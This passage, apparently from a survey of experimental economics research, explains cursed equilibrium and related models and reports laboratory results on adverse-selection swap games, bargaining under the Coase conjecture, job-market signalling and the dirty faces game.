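The best cutoff for a first mover in round one is 51, and the best change between the first two rounds, averaged over the three positions, is −11.3. The minority of students who lowered their cutoffs from round to round at the end of the experiment had done so from the start, and with practice they only lowered them by more. Hardly anyone switched from a flat cutoff to a falling one midway through. Wilson (2017), in *The Times They are A-Changin'; But are We Changin' with 'em?*, an earlier working paper on the experiment, calls the minority's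 solution "introspective rather than learned". The best predictor of belonging to this minority was the student's score on a short test of questions with a tempting wrong answer.

After enough swaps that brought them a ball worth 1, the other students became more pessimistic about swapping and lowered their cutoff in every round, including the first, where the leftover ball was as good as ever. The control group's cutoffs rose slightly over the same period. The pessimistic students had adjusted sensibly to the average result of their swaps, but they hadn't discovered that the quality of the leftover ball depends on the round. More practice won't help them if they never separate their past results by round.

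Cursed equilibrium correctly predicts a flat cutoff, but it predicts the same cutoff in both versions of the game, whereas players adjust theirs.

The adjustment also makes the mistake harder to notice. A student who uses a cutoff of 51 throughout will sometimes give up a 45 in round three and get a 1, which might eventually make her suspicious of late swaps. If she lowers her cutoff to 44, she avoids that loss, but she also keeps a 45 in round one when she should swap it. She is unlikely to discover this second mistake, because she never learns which ball was left over then.

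She also had little financial reason to look further. Over half the balls are worth 1 or 100, and any reasonable cutoff leads to the right choice for those. By my calculation, a first mover who used 51 in every round would lose about half a point per game on average compared with the best cutoffs. A point was worth 10 cents, and only two of the first 20 games and the last game counted toward her earnings. Low stakes may well explain why so few people learned from their results, but not why about a third of the students, playing for the same money, saw the point almost at once.

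### More feedback, advice from others, and nobody else in the game

Perhaps the students failed because they never saw how the bad balls got into the pool. In another version, after each game, 60 students could see everything the other players had done. Their results were much the same, and only 23 per cent of them had falling cutoffs at the end.

Another 72 students chatted in groups of three before the last game, which they played with people from other chat groups. The computer picked one member's result to pay all three, so anyone who understood the game had a reason to explain it. About a quarter of the students explained in the chat why the pool gets worse. If they were spread randomly across groups, more than half of the groups had at least one such person. Yet only 31 per cent of students had falling cutoffs in the last game, and average behaviour was not significantly different from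 the main version. Most students who read an explanation evidently did not act on it. Good advice also did little for people bidding on a single firm of uncertain value in the experiment by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues.

The version that bears most directly on cursedness had no other players. Thirty-six students played alone, knowing that if they swapped in round one, the computer would give them a random one of the three balls they didn't hold. In round two it would first remove the best of the three, and in round three the best two. The average value of a swap falls from 50.5 to 33.5 and then to 16.4. The rules state how the pool changes, and players had no opponent whose motives they could overlook, but again only a third of the students had falling cutoffs. As with Charness and Levin's cards, people made the same mistake without an opponent. Wrong beliefs about other players therefore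 can't be the whole cause of the flat cutoffs, and may not be a large part of it.

People fail to learn in similar ways in problems with no hidden pool. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, studied base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge how likely something is from the evidence without considering how common it was to begin with. Their subjects kept making this mistake while they accumulated feedback that could have shown them the best choice.

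### Moving in sequence is not the same as seeing what happened

Most people in this game ignored what had already happened, even though everyone moves in sequence and the best choice depends only on past events. In the voting and trading experiments, by contrast, people did much better once they could see the computers' votes or the price. Araujo and colleagues conclude that moving in sequence is not enough by itself to prevent cursed behaviour, and that the gains in earlier studies probably came from removing uncertainty.

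That seems right to me, because the earlier experiments changed more than the order of play. A voter who sees that the two computers disagree knows that the crucial event has happened, whereas a player in round three knows only that somebody has probably thrown out a bad ball by now. Even if that has already happened, she has to imagine it, just as she would a future event.

Another version of the game partly supports this. In it, 69 students saw each swap as it happened, so only the number of swaps mattered, not the time. If nobody has swapped, the leftover ball is worth 50.5 on average and the best cutoff is 51. After one swap by a player who follows the best rule, the ball is worth 13.25 on average and the best cutoff is 14. After two such swaps, the best cutoff is 3. In games 11 to 20, the students' average cutoffs were roughly 41 after no swaps, 35 after one and 31 after two.

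Seeing the swaps helped some people. About half of these students consistently lowered their cutoff as the swaps accumulated, whereas about a quarter in the main version, by a similar measure, lowered theirs with time. But the average response was far too small. Full SCE predicts a cutoff of 14 after one swap, while the actual average was close to 36, the cutoff given by the CSE rule for revising beliefs with a χ of 0.6. A mixture of people who understood the swap and people who ignored it would produce the same figure, and I think that is more likely given how the students divided in the main version. In Louis's apple game, too, seeing the other player's move changed the behaviour of only about a third of the participants.

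### Staying in one position

If most people can learn an average but not what it depends on, they should do better when their experience comes from one point in time. Araujo and colleagues tested this in a companion experiment with 144 students. They ran 40 games without the coin flips, so each player saw her ball's value on her only turn. Half the students got a new random position in each game, and the other half kept the same position. The best cutoffs are 51 for the first mover, 32 for the second and 22 for the third. In a final extra game, everyone named a cutoff for all three positions.

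Some students did not lower their cutoffs from position to position in that extra game. The table shows how they had played in game 40.

| Average cutoff in game 40 | First mover | Second mover | Third mover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position changed at random | 41.5 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Same position throughout | 49.1 | 41.5 | 31.6 |

People who had moved between positions used about the same cutoff in all of them. First and third movers who had stayed in one position were much closer to the best cutoff than people who had moved, even though their answers in the extra game showed no sign that they knew positions mattered. They had seen only early outcomes or only late ones, so learning from the average outcome moved them towards the right cutoff. Second movers who had stayed in one position were slightly further from the best cutoff than people who had moved. The pool in the middle position is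 about as bad as the average over all three, so staying there gives much the same experience as moving.

Keeping people in one role does not always help them learn. In *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment*, Fudenberg and Vespa (2019) compared senders who kept one type throughout a signalling game with senders who received a new type each round. Learning theory predicts that some senders can keep making a poor choice indefinitely only when their type is fixed, because they never gather the experience that would correct them. The results agreed with this prediction. A fixed role helps when players can learn the better choice from that role's own results, but it hurts when they could learn it only by trying something they never try.

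Araujo and colleagues expect people who understand selection to be more common in jobs that depend on it, such as insurance, finance and hiring, so professional markets may come closer to equilibrium than the students in their experiment did. They may be right, but a professional who has spent years in one position could also have found the right price without knowing what it depends on, and she would then be no better prepared than a student if her position changed.

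## Bargaining over several rounds when one side knows more

In the game with the worsening pool, players had to guess from the passing of time that somebody had thrown out a bad ball. A seller who haggles with one buyer has better evidence, because she hears him refuse. Suppose she doesn't know how much he values her goods. Buyers who value the goods highly lose more by waiting, so they tend to accept sooner. Each refusal therefore makes it more likely that he values them little.

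Suppose half of all buyers have a high value, and 80 per cent of these accept the first price while no low-value buyer does. Out of 100 buyers, 40 accept and 60 refuse, and 10 of the 60 have a high value. After a refusal, the correct probability that the buyer has a high value is therefore 1/6. Under the CSE rule, which takes a weighted average of the old belief and the correct one, a seller with a χ of 0.5 believes it is ½ × ½ + ½ × 1/6, or 1/3.

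Cursedness can change the price a seller asks. Suppose a high-value buyer will pay up to $100 and a low-value one up to $25, and the seller treats each offer as her last. After a refusal, asking $100 again is worth about $17 on average, so she should drop to $25. The cursed seller thinks it is worth $33 and keeps asking for $100. If 80 per cent of the remaining high-value buyers accept this second offer, another refusal lowers her estimate of the chance that the buyer is high-value to about 21 per cent. Asking $100 now seems worth only about $21 to her, so she cuts the price to $25.

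A buyer who expects this has a reason to refuse even a price he would otherwise accept. The seller then has to lower her first price to sell anything early, which makes buyers expect still lower prices later. Ronald Coase suggested in 1972 that a monopolist selling durable goods would face this problem. If she can't commit to a price and can make offers in quick succession, she ends up charging little more than the lowest-value buyer would pay, almost from the start. This is the Coase conjecture, and the mathematics is the same for one buyer whose value is unknown as for many buyers.

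Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, calculate a seller's opening price when the goods are worth nothing to her and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 400. If she could commit to one price, she would ask 200. If she can't, she opens at 169 when a deal loses 35 per cent of its value with each round of waiting, at 122 when it loses 20 per cent, and at 81 when it loses 5 per cent.

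### A cursed seller may do better

Ordinary cursed equilibrium predicts the same prices as the standard theory here, because the buyer's value matters to the seller only because it determines what he will pay. CSE predicts different prices, since the seller has to revise her beliefs between offers.

Fong, Lin and Palfrey (2025), in *Supplemental Appendix of Cursed Sequential Equilibrium*, solve a version with two offers and a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If buyers worth more than v accept the first price, the seller's price after a refusal is

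second price = v / [2 × (χv + 1 − χ)]

A rational seller asks v/2, the best price for the buyers who remain. A fully cursed seller asks ½, the best price for the buyers she started with. If waiting costs both sides 20 per cent, their formulas give these results:

| | χ = 0 | χ = 0.5 | χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Buyers who accept it | Worth over 0.75 | Worth over 0.63 | Worth over 0.50 |
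| Price after a refusal | 0.375 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Seller's average profit | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.25 |

A more cursed seller earns more, because buyers know that she won't cut the price by much and so have less reason to wait. The fully cursed seller earns as much as one who could commit to a single price, and she would ask ½ again if she had a third offer. She could not tell from her profits that she was making a mistake, and the only sign would be that nobody ever accepted her second offer.

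This result depends on buyers knowing how she will behave. If they expect the price to fall, they will wait, and she will sell less than she hoped. A cursed seller also does not always open higher than a rational one. If buyers are much more impatient than the seller, a rational seller opens high to profit from their impatience, and a fully cursed one opens somewhat lower.

### Haggling with somewhere else to go

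Chang, Kim and Lim tested their version of the game in a laboratory in Hong Kong. After a refusal there was an 80 per cent chance of another round, and otherwise both players got nothing. Each participant played seven games in the same role, buyer or seller, with a new partner each time.

One group of 44 played this way. In two other groups, with 124 people in total, the buyer could also leave at any time and collect a guaranteed 50 or 60, like a shopper who can buy a substitute elsewhere. Simon Board and Marek Pycia proved in 2014 that such an alternative, however small, should overturn the Coase conjecture.

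Their argument starts with the lowest-value buyer. Suppose a buyer gets 50 by leaving. The seller never has a reason to ask less than the lowest remaining buyer would pay, which is his value minus 50. He therefore can't gain by waiting, and waiting is costly, so he leaves at once. The next-lowest buyer is then the lowest and leaves for the same reason, and so on. Every buyer therefore either accepts the first price or leaves, and the seller can ask 175, the price she would choose if she could commit to it. If a buyer refused and stayed, she would still have no reason to cut the price.

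| | No alternative: predicted | No alternative: actual | Alternative: predicted | Alternative: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First price | 122 | 237 | 170 to 175 | 202 |
| Average number of rounds | More than 1 | 2.89 | 1 | 1.56 |
| Seller's average profit | 76 | 78 | 82.5 to 87.5 | 63 |

Sellers were predicted to earn more when buyers had an alternative, but they earned less. When buyers had no alternative, sellers' profit was close to the prediction, but only because a higher price happened to offset more refusals. Sellers asked almost twice the predicted price, and 87 per cent of buyers refused it, compared with a predicted 60 per cent or so.

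Among buyers with an alternative, about half of those who would have done better to leave than to accept the first price refused it and waited, as did 42 per cent of those who would have done better to accept. In theory, neither group should have done this.

Many of these refusals were sensible. In theory, a seller facing buyers with an alternative should never cut her price by more than 12.5 or 15 after the first round, but the trend in the data implies a cut of about 43 from a first price of 200. Suppose a buyer values the good at 250 and can get 50 by leaving. Accepting a price of 200 also gets him 50. If he waits for a price of 157, he has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 93, which is worth about 74 on average.

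When buyers could leave for a payoff, the average value of those still bargaining fell little or not at all. Where leaving paid 50, the average was 229 in round one and 219 in round four. Where it paid 60, the average rose from 213 to 261. When buyers had no alternative, it fell from 227 to 178. The refusals therefore gave sellers whose buyers could leave little or no reason to cut their prices, yet these sellers cut them sharply.

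### Weak inference, or doubts about the buyer?

After each refusal, the sellers stated the range they thought contained the buyer's value. They earned nothing for accuracy, but they saw their answer again when they chose the next price.

In theory, refusals should lower the top of this range when buyers have no alternative. The top fell from round to round but stayed higher than predicted. Weak inference of the kind CSE describes could explain this and the high first prices, since a very cursed seller holds out because she thinks a refusal will leave her with as good a buyer as before. But she should then cut her price too little, and Chang and colleagues found that these sellers cut it too much.

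When buyers could leave, the bottom of the range should have risen. Even if the next price were zero, a buyer who valued the good at less than 62.5 would do better to leave with 50 than to take an 80 per cent chance of another round. (The threshold is 75 when leaving pays 60.) But 29 of 59 sellers gave an average lower limit below these thresholds. The average lower limit across all answers was 82 when buyers could leave and 71 when they could not, a difference that was only marginally significant and faded in the last four games. The top of the range fell much as it did when buyers could not leave.

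These sellers readily concluded that high-value buyers had gone but hardly considered that low-value buyers might have gone too. If they had simply learned too little from refusals, they would have been slow to reach either conclusion. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to doubt about whether other people are rational. A seller who isn't sure that low-value buyers leave when they should will cut her price to attract them, and a buyer who expects the cut will wait.

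A seller is right to have such a doubt if a few buyers do keep bargaining because they are too optimistic. Chang and colleagues show that if sellers may make small errors, even a tiny share of optimists can overturn Board and Pycia's result, because other buyers can then gain by behaving like optimists.

The question about ranges can't show how much each explanation contributes. A CSE seller with any χ above zero never rules out a value she once thought possible, so if she took the question literally she would answer "50 to 400" after every refusal. A rational seller who thought that any buyer might refuse by accident would give the same answer. Asking for the probability that the buyer's value was below 100, for example, would have allowed a comparison between the seller's belief and the actual share of such buyers among those who stayed.

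A single-round control with another 72 people rules out two simpler explanations. In it, a buyer who refused the price received 50. Sellers asked 167 on average, statistically no different from the best price of 175, so they could price well when they didn't have to think about later rounds. Buyers accepted almost exactly when the price left them more than 50, so they were not rejecting profitable deals as unfair.

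Taken literally, full SCE also conflicts with sellers' good pricing in the control. A buyer can accept or refuse at any price, so SCE groups his choices at all prices together. A fully cursed seller therefore thinks the buyer is as likely to accept 390 as 60, and she asks for the highest price the rules allow. The causal variant, in which players know that their own moves affect others, avoids this prediction. An SCE seller would also interpret refusals correctly, so SCE can't explain sellers who misread them.

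### Two rounds and three kinds of buyer

*Unveiling the Failure of Positive Selection* (Chang, Kim and Lim, 2024) used a simpler game to find out where the reasoning goes wrong. The buyer has a low, middle or high value and can always leave and take a guaranteed amount. The seller chooses among three prices, and there are at most two rounds. With a small probability, the computer sends the pair to round two whatever the buyer has chosen, so a seller who gets there can't be sure that the buyer refused.

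Board and Pycia's argument now takes three steps:

- A low-value buyer leaves at once, so a buyer who refuses probably has a middle or high value.
- A middle-value buyer sees that the price won't fall far enough to help him, so he doesn't wait either. A refusal then points to a high value.
- A high-value buyer has no reason to wait for a price that won't fall. Nobody refuses by choice, so only the computer can have sent the pair to round two, and the seller has learned nothing about the buyer.

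About 42 per cent of first offers were refused. Roughly 37 per cent of sellers' stated beliefs were consistent with the first step, 25 per cent with the second and 7 per cent with the third. Sellers earned much less than they could have in theory.

A seller who completes all three steps ends up with the belief she started with, and so does a fully cursed seller, who ignores the refusal. At most 7 per cent of stated beliefs matched the starting one, so few sellers can have been fully cursed. Chang and colleagues used second-round prices to tell the two types apart, and more than half of the sellers in this 7 per cent were naive.

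The other results are harder to interpret. Most sellers failed at the first step, which only requires them to trust that a low-value buyer will take the better of two payoffs. A partly cursed seller would fail there, because she carries over some of her original belief that the buyer has a low value. So would a seller who thinks that buyers often make mistakes, and that belief would have been reasonable, since buyers refused two offers in five.

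### Earlier tests of the Coase conjecture

Most earlier experiments had also contradicted the conjecture. Chang and colleagues list Rapoport, Erev and Zwick (1995) and Cason and Reynolds (2005) among the studies in which sellers opened well above the price that would be best if they could make only one offer. These sellers also tended to open higher when delay reduced payoffs less, although the theory predicts lower opening prices in that case.

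Reynolds (2000), in *Durable-goods monopoly*, found a milder version of this. Average prices were below the one-period monopoly price in every setting. But sellers opened higher with several periods than with only one, again the opposite of what the theory predicts. Prices then tended to fall, faster when a seller bargained with one buyer than when she sold in a market. Many buyers held off buying, so they at least seem to have expected the cuts.

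Weak inference from refusals can't be the only cause of high first prices, because a seller names her first price before any buyer has refused. She may also plan to start high and come down, without considering what buyers will do once they notice. She would then be failing to anticipate buyers' reasoning, but not neglecting the link between what they know and what they do.

Practice seems to have helped less than instruction. In Hong Kong, first prices fell by about 3 points from one game to the next, whether or not buyers had an alternative. This was an improvement, since sellers who opened lower earned more, but at that rate the no-alternative group would have needed about 40 games to reach the predicted price of 122. Nothing else important changed over the seven games. The fall in prices may not show that sellers understood why buyers wait, because an adapter of the kind found in Bonn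 would also lower her first price after a refusal.

Güth, Ockenfels and Ritzberger ran a market experiment in 1995 with one seller, ten buyers and two or three trading periods per game. According to EconPort's *Experiments on Durable Good Monopoly*, prices were much higher than predicted and did not respond as predicted to changes in the game. Prices came closer to the theory when participants had been trained to analyse such games.

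Dislike of inequality could explain why buyers in the Hong Kong data mostly accepted prices that gave them at least half the gain from trade. But it doesn't explain why buyers with an alternative refused a price and waited, since a buyer who resents an unfair price should leave and take the sure payment. It also doesn't explain why sellers asked for less when buyers could leave. Chang and colleagues raise another possibility, which they didn't test, that a buyer who stays is doing the seller a favour and hopes for a low price in return.

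In 2022, Jack Fanning and Andrew Kloosterman tested bargaining in which the responder's private information was his concern for fairness, meaning the smallest share of a sum he would accept. People differ in this limit, and someone who turns down a small share probably has a high one. A proposer who can keep making offers indefinitely should therefore raise them after a rejection, and a responder who foresees this should hold out. By Coase's argument, the proposer should then make a generous offer at the start. Chang and colleagues report that the results agreed with this. First offers, the smallest offers people would accept, responders' earnings and efficiency were all higher with repeated offers than with a single one.

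This is some of the clearest support for the conjecture. This may be because participants relied on their own sense of fairness instead of an artificial value shown on a screen, and also because a proposer could guess other people's limits from her own.

### When the seller knows the quality

When only the seller knows an item's quality, a seller who holds out longer probably has a better item, because the owner of a valuable one will turn down a price that the owner of a poor one would accept. Olivier Bochet and Simon Siegenthaler have studied this kind of bargaining in laboratory experiments on delay as a signal and on competition between buyers.

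In one example, an object is equally likely to be poor or good. A poor one is worth nothing to the seller and 40 to a buyer, and a good one is worth 60 to the seller and 70 to a buyer. Two buyers compete by naming prices over two rounds, and waiting until the second round halves the value of any deal. With only one round, good objects would never sell, because the average object is worth 55 to a buyer and the owner of a good one wants at least 60.

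With two rounds, rational buyers bid 40 in the first round. The owner of a poor object accepts, since even a price of 70 in the next round would be worth only 35 to her now. The owner of a good object refuses, so the buyers learn that her object is good. They bid 70 in the second round, and she sells.

Cursed buyers, if they follow CSE, bid too much at first and too little later:

| Buyers' χ | First bid | Buyer's result | Bid after a refusal | Buyer's result |
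|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Gets a poor object, breaks even | 70 | Gets a good object, breaks even |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | Gets a poor object, loses 7.5 | 62.5 | Gets a good object, gains 7.5 |
| 1 | 55 | Gets a poor object, loses 15 | 55 | No sale |

Buyers who miss the link only while it is hypothetical, as in SCE, would also bid 55 at first and lose 15 if the seller accepts, but they would learn from a refusal and raise their bid to 70. An experimenter could therefore compare the theories by measuring how far bids rise after a refusal.

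Competition makes the mistake expensive. A fully cursed buyer with no rival would offer almost nothing, buy only poor objects and make close to 40 on each. With a rival, she has to bid up to what she thinks the object is worth, so her misjudgement costs her money.

Losses are also easier to notice in this example than in the takeover game, where one purchase in three makes money, because every first-round purchase by a fully cursed buyer loses 15. If she finds out what she has bought, she will see only poor objects and may well learn to bid 40. But if she concludes that objects in general are worth 40, she will also bid 40 after a refusal, when the object is worth 70. Her losses would disappear over the rounds, but the good objects would still go unsold.

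## Signalling and dirty faces: inference from messages, education and inaction

A seller who refuses 40 because her object is worth more reveals its quality unintentionally. In a signalling game, the informed player, called the sender, acts first, knowing that a receiver who lacks his information will see his action, draw conclusions from it and respond. For example, a job applicant may take a degree to influence what an employer concludes about him, and the employer then has to judge which applicants would have found the degree worth the effort.

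In CSE, the receiver learns too little from the sender's action, but the sender predicts her response correctly because she has no private information for him to overlook. In SCE, a fully cursed receiver interprets the sender's action correctly, but the sender may not realise that her response depends on his action.

Fong and colleagues show the difference in a game where the sender chooses message A or B and the receiver answers L or R. The sender is one of two types, but his payoff depends only on the message and the answer:

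| Sender's payoff | Receiver answers L | Receiver answers R |
|---|---|---|
| Message A | 2 | −1 |
| Message B | 4 | 1 |

The receiver's best response to B is always R. If she learns nothing about the sender's type from A, she should answer A with L. The sender can therefore get 2 by choosing A, and CSE allows this outcome at every χ. But a fully cursed SCE sender who is used to getting L after A thinks that L would also follow B. He expects 4 from B, switches to it and gets 1. He then thinks that R would also follow A, so he expects −1 from A and stays with B. A χ above 1/3 is enough to make an SCE sender switch from A to B.

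### Senders who expect a naive receiver

Fong and colleagues re-examine two signalling games, numbered 3 and 4, from an experiment that Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt published in 1993. The sender is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2, and he sends message I or S. The receiver has three possible answers, and C is her best answer to either message if she has learned nothing about the sender's type.

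Standard theory makes the same prediction for both games. Each has one equilibrium in which both types send I and another in which both send S. A common rule for discarding equilibria that rest on far-fetched beliefs, the intuitive criterion, leaves only the one with I. The senders behaved quite differently in the later rounds:

| Sender | Payoff from I if the answer is C | Payoff from S if the answer is C | Share who sent I |
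|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, Game 3 | 45 | 30 | 97% |
| Type 1, Game 4 | 30 | 45 | 0% |
| Type 2, Game 3 | 30 | 45 | 46% |
| Type 2, Game 4 | 30 | 45 | 44% |

Brandts and Holt suggested that some receivers are naive and answer C to every message. Type 1 senders who expect this should choose I in Game 3 and S in Game 4, and they did. CSE gives the same result. Whatever the message, a CSE receiver believes the chance of type 1 is at least χ/2. When χ exceeds 2/3, neither standard equilibrium exists in Game 3. In the remaining equilibrium, the two types send different messages and the receiver answers C to both.

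Type 2 senders fit this account less well. They should all have sent S if every receiver answered C, but nearly half sent I. In Game 3 a mixture of receivers could explain the split, because a type 2 sender earns 45 from S if the receiver answers C but only 15 if the receiver answers D, the best answer to a known type 2. If half the receivers answer S with C, he earns 30 on average from either message. In Game 4 he earns 30 from I whichever answer he gets, so he should prefer S if more than two-thirds of receivers answer it with C. C would have been the receivers' best answer to S, since most S messages in that game came from type 1.

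The senders, rather than the receivers, could have been cursed. A type 1 sender who thinks that receivers will give the same answer, C or D, to either message expects to earn 15 more by sending I in Game 3 and 15 more by sending S in Game 4. Full SCE therefore predicts his choices even if every receiver is rational. The receivers' answers to S in Game 3 would help separate the two explanations. Only about one in twenty S messages in that game came from a type 1 sender, so a rational or fully cursed SCE receiver should answer D, while a CSE receiver with a χ above about 0.52 should answer C.

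Play did not reach equilibrium with practice. Lin and Tan (2025) report in *Cursed Job Market Signaling* that a significant share of senders kept believing, wrongly, that receivers ignore the link between messages and types. If that belief was wrong, the senders made the lasting mistake.

### A candidate who takes no position

In *Experimental study of cursed equilibrium in a signaling game* (Szembrot, 2017), the senders were election candidates who either truthfully announced their preferred policy or took no position, and participants voted between them. Candidates with extreme preferences have the most reason to take no position, so a rational voter should infer that a candidate who does so is probably extreme.

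Cursedness could change a vote. Suppose a candidate's preferred policy is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps away from the voter's, and candidates at 2 or 3 keep quiet. A silent candidate is then 2.5 steps away on average. A fully cursed voter expects him to be 1.5 steps away, the average of all candidates, so she prefers him to a rival who has announced a policy 2 steps away. A partly cursed voter does the same if her χ is above ½.

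Szembrot estimated a model in which voters could differ in how cursed they were. About 32 per cent of choices between candidates were consistent with correct inference, 32 per cent implied no inference, and 36 per cent implied some but too little. Full SCE predicts correct inference throughout, because voters had already seen which candidates stayed silent. About a quarter of Esponda and Vespa's sequential voters also failed to use votes they could see.

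Participants' stated beliefs showed that they were often very unsure what strategies other people were using. A voter who doesn't know which candidates stay silent can learn less from silence, so her weak inference could be reasonable. Szembrot limits this problem by basing the estimates on rounds in which a computer program played the candidates, so doubts about whether a candidate was rational or sophisticated can't explain the estimates. Quantal response, in which mistakes are rarer the more they reduce a player's payoff, didn't match the pattern of voters' mistakes either.

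### Less education, and a smaller reward for it

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market explains why people might pay for education that teaches them nothing useful. Workers know their own ability, but employers don't. Able workers find education easier, so they can use it to distinguish themselves, as long as copying them isn't worthwhile for less able workers. The education is a waste, since everyone would produce as much without it.

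Lin and Tan apply CSE to this model and find that workers buy less education when players are more cursed. Suppose workers are equally likely to have an ability of 10 or 50, and employers pay each worker his expected output. A unit of education costs an able worker 9 and a less able one 45. If only able workers buy it, a rational employer pays 50 to educated workers and 10 to the others. A cursed employer puts weight χ on the average output of 30, so she pays 50 − 20χ and 10 + 20χ. Education therefore raises pay by less, so a smaller amount of it is enough to deter less able workers.

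| Employers' χ | Wage with education | Wage without | Least education that separates the types | Able worker's wage minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 0.89 units | 42 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 0.44 units | 36 |
| 0.9 | 32 | 28 | 0.09 units | 31.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | None | 30 |

Education can separate the types at any χ below 1, but at exactly 1 nobody gets any. Below 1 there are many equilibria, some with more education than necessary. Lin and Tan adapt the intuitive criterion to cursed players, and it selects the separating equilibrium with the least waste. They conclude that cursedness makes signalling more efficient. In this example, though, only the less able workers benefit, because able workers lose more in wages than they save on education.

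An earlier experiment, Kübler, Müller and Normann's *Job-market signaling and screening* (2008), used the same abilities and costs, but its workers could buy only one unit of education or none. It therefore can't show whether cursed employers lead workers to buy smaller amounts, but it allows a partial check because it shows how much employers paid for education.

In the signalling version, the worker chose first and two or three employers then bid for him. In the screening version, employers first named a wage for each choice and the worker then chose. The 126 participants at Royal Holloway, University of London, played 48 rounds, taking turns as worker and employer. After every round they saw the worker's type, his choice and all the wage offers.

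Able workers bought education in 49 to 72 per cent of cases, depending on the version, and less able ones in 7 to 14 per cent. Employers paid educated workers more, but the difference was much smaller than the 40 points that standard theory predicts:

| | Signalling, 2 employers | Signalling, 3 employers | Screening, 2 employers | Screening, 3 employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra wage for education, first 6 or 8 rounds | 6.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | −5.1 |
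| Extra wage for education, last 6 or 8 rounds | 15.8 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 15.6 |
| True difference in average ability, last 6 or 8 rounds | 32 | 30 | 33 | 32 |

The last row adds employers' average profits to the wages they paid, which allows for workers who didn't follow the theory. Even at the end, employers were paying only 50 to 70 per cent of the difference that education really indicated. Under the CSE rule, this corresponds to a χ of about 0.3 to 0.5. Over the whole experiment, employers in three of the four versions also lost money on uneducated workers and made money on educated ones, as partly cursed employers would.

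Cursedness isn't the only possible cause. In the signalling version with two employers, wages were too low for both kinds of worker, which suggests weak competition. Kübler and colleagues suggest that employers may dislike losses. An employer who bids high for an educated worker risks a large loss if the worker turns out to be less able, so she may bid less even if she understands what education means. Early experience could also matter, because some less able workers bought education in the first rounds, and employers who remembered this had reason to be cautious.

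Employers improved with experience. In every version, the extra wage for education started below the able workers' cost of 9 points and rose enough to cover it by the end. Kübler and colleagues could find no rational explanation for the able workers who bought education at a loss in the early rounds, but by continuing to buy it, these workers gave employers the evidence they needed to learn.

The two versions also provide a rough test of whether seeing a choice helps. Employers in the signalling version had already seen the worker's choice, while those in the screening version had to imagine who would accept each wage. Over all 48 rounds, the implied χ is about 0.4 to 0.5 with signalling and about 0.6 with screening, a difference in the direction SCE predicts. But full SCE predicts no underpayment for education in the signalling version, and by the last rounds neither version was consistently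 better.

### Learning from someone who does nothing

In the dirty faces game, players have to learn from what others don't do. J. E. Littlewood described three ladies in a railway carriage, all with dirty faces and all laughing, until one realises that her own face must be dirty too. If it were clean, one of the others would have worked out that the third was laughing at her, and stopped laughing.

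*The dirty faces game revisited* (2007), by Ralph Bayer and Mickey Chan, tested the puzzle in an experiment. In the two-player version, each player's face is dirty with probability 2/3. Each sees the other's face but not her own, and a public announcement tells both players if at least one face is dirty. Both then decide at the same time whether to claim to be dirty or wait. If both wait, they see this and choose once more. A correct claim earns 100 and a wrong one loses 400. Both amounts shrink by a fifth in the second period, and a player who never claims gets nothing.

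- A player who sees a clean face knows that her own must be dirty, so she claims at once.
- A player who sees a dirty face has a 2/3 chance of being dirty herself. A claim would lose her 67 on average, so she waits.
- If the other player also waits, he can't have seen a clean face. Her own face must therefore be dirty, and she claims in the second period.

A fully cursed CSE player learns nothing from the other player's waiting and never claims if she sees a dirty face. A partly cursed player lowers her estimate of the chance that her own face is clean from 1/3 to χ/3. Claiming is worthwhile only if that chance is at most 1/5, so she claims if her χ is at most 0.6. Full SCE predicts the standard outcome, because she has seen the other player wait.

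Forty-two people played this version for 14 rounds. Another 48 played a version with three players and three periods, in which someone who sees two dirty faces should wait twice before claiming. Lin (2022), in *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information*, reanalysed the data:

| Version | Faces the player saw | Period | Correct choice | Share who made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
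| Two players | Clean | 1 | Claim | 94% |
| Two players | Dirty | 1 | Wait | 79% |
| Two players | Dirty | 2 | Claim | 62% |
| Three players | Both clean | 1 | Claim | 92% |
| Three players | One dirty | 1 | Wait | 61% |
| Three players | One dirty | 2 | Claim | 58% |
| Three players | Two dirty | 1 | Wait | 76% |
| Three players | Two dirty | 2 | Wait | 79% |
| Three players | Two dirty | 3 | Claim | 36% |

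Nearly everyone who needed no inference chose correctly. In the two-player version, 38 per cent of those who saw a dirty face and then saw the other player wait did not claim. For this to be the better choice, they would have had to believe that players who saw a clean face failed to claim at once about 40 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 6 per cent.

Cursedness can't explain the opposite mistake of claiming too early. In the two-player game, about a fifth of the choices made on first seeing a dirty face were immediate claims, which lose money on average at any χ. In the three-player game, people claimed immediately more often when they saw one dirty face than when they saw two, although their own face was equally likely to be dirty in both cases. Lin suggests that some players may not have fully taken in the faces they saw.

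Roberto Weber had run a similar experiment in 2001, with fewer groups, nine repetitions and no penalty for delay. According to Lin, about half the subjects in each experiment could not do two steps of reasoning.

Lin also found no significant difference between the first seven rounds of Bayer and Chan's experiment and the last seven. Players had little feedback to learn from, because the computer told them what they had earned but not whether their faces had been dirty. Someone who waited too long earned nothing and never found out that a claim would have paid.

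### Cursed players or a few steps of reasoning

Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey also developed the dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, a theory of limited reasoning for games played in stages. Level-0 players make every move at random. Unlike in the level-k model, players at level 2 and above think the others are a mixture of all lower levels, and they know the true proportions of those levels. As the game goes on, players learn from one another's moves about hidden types and about how sophisticated the others are.

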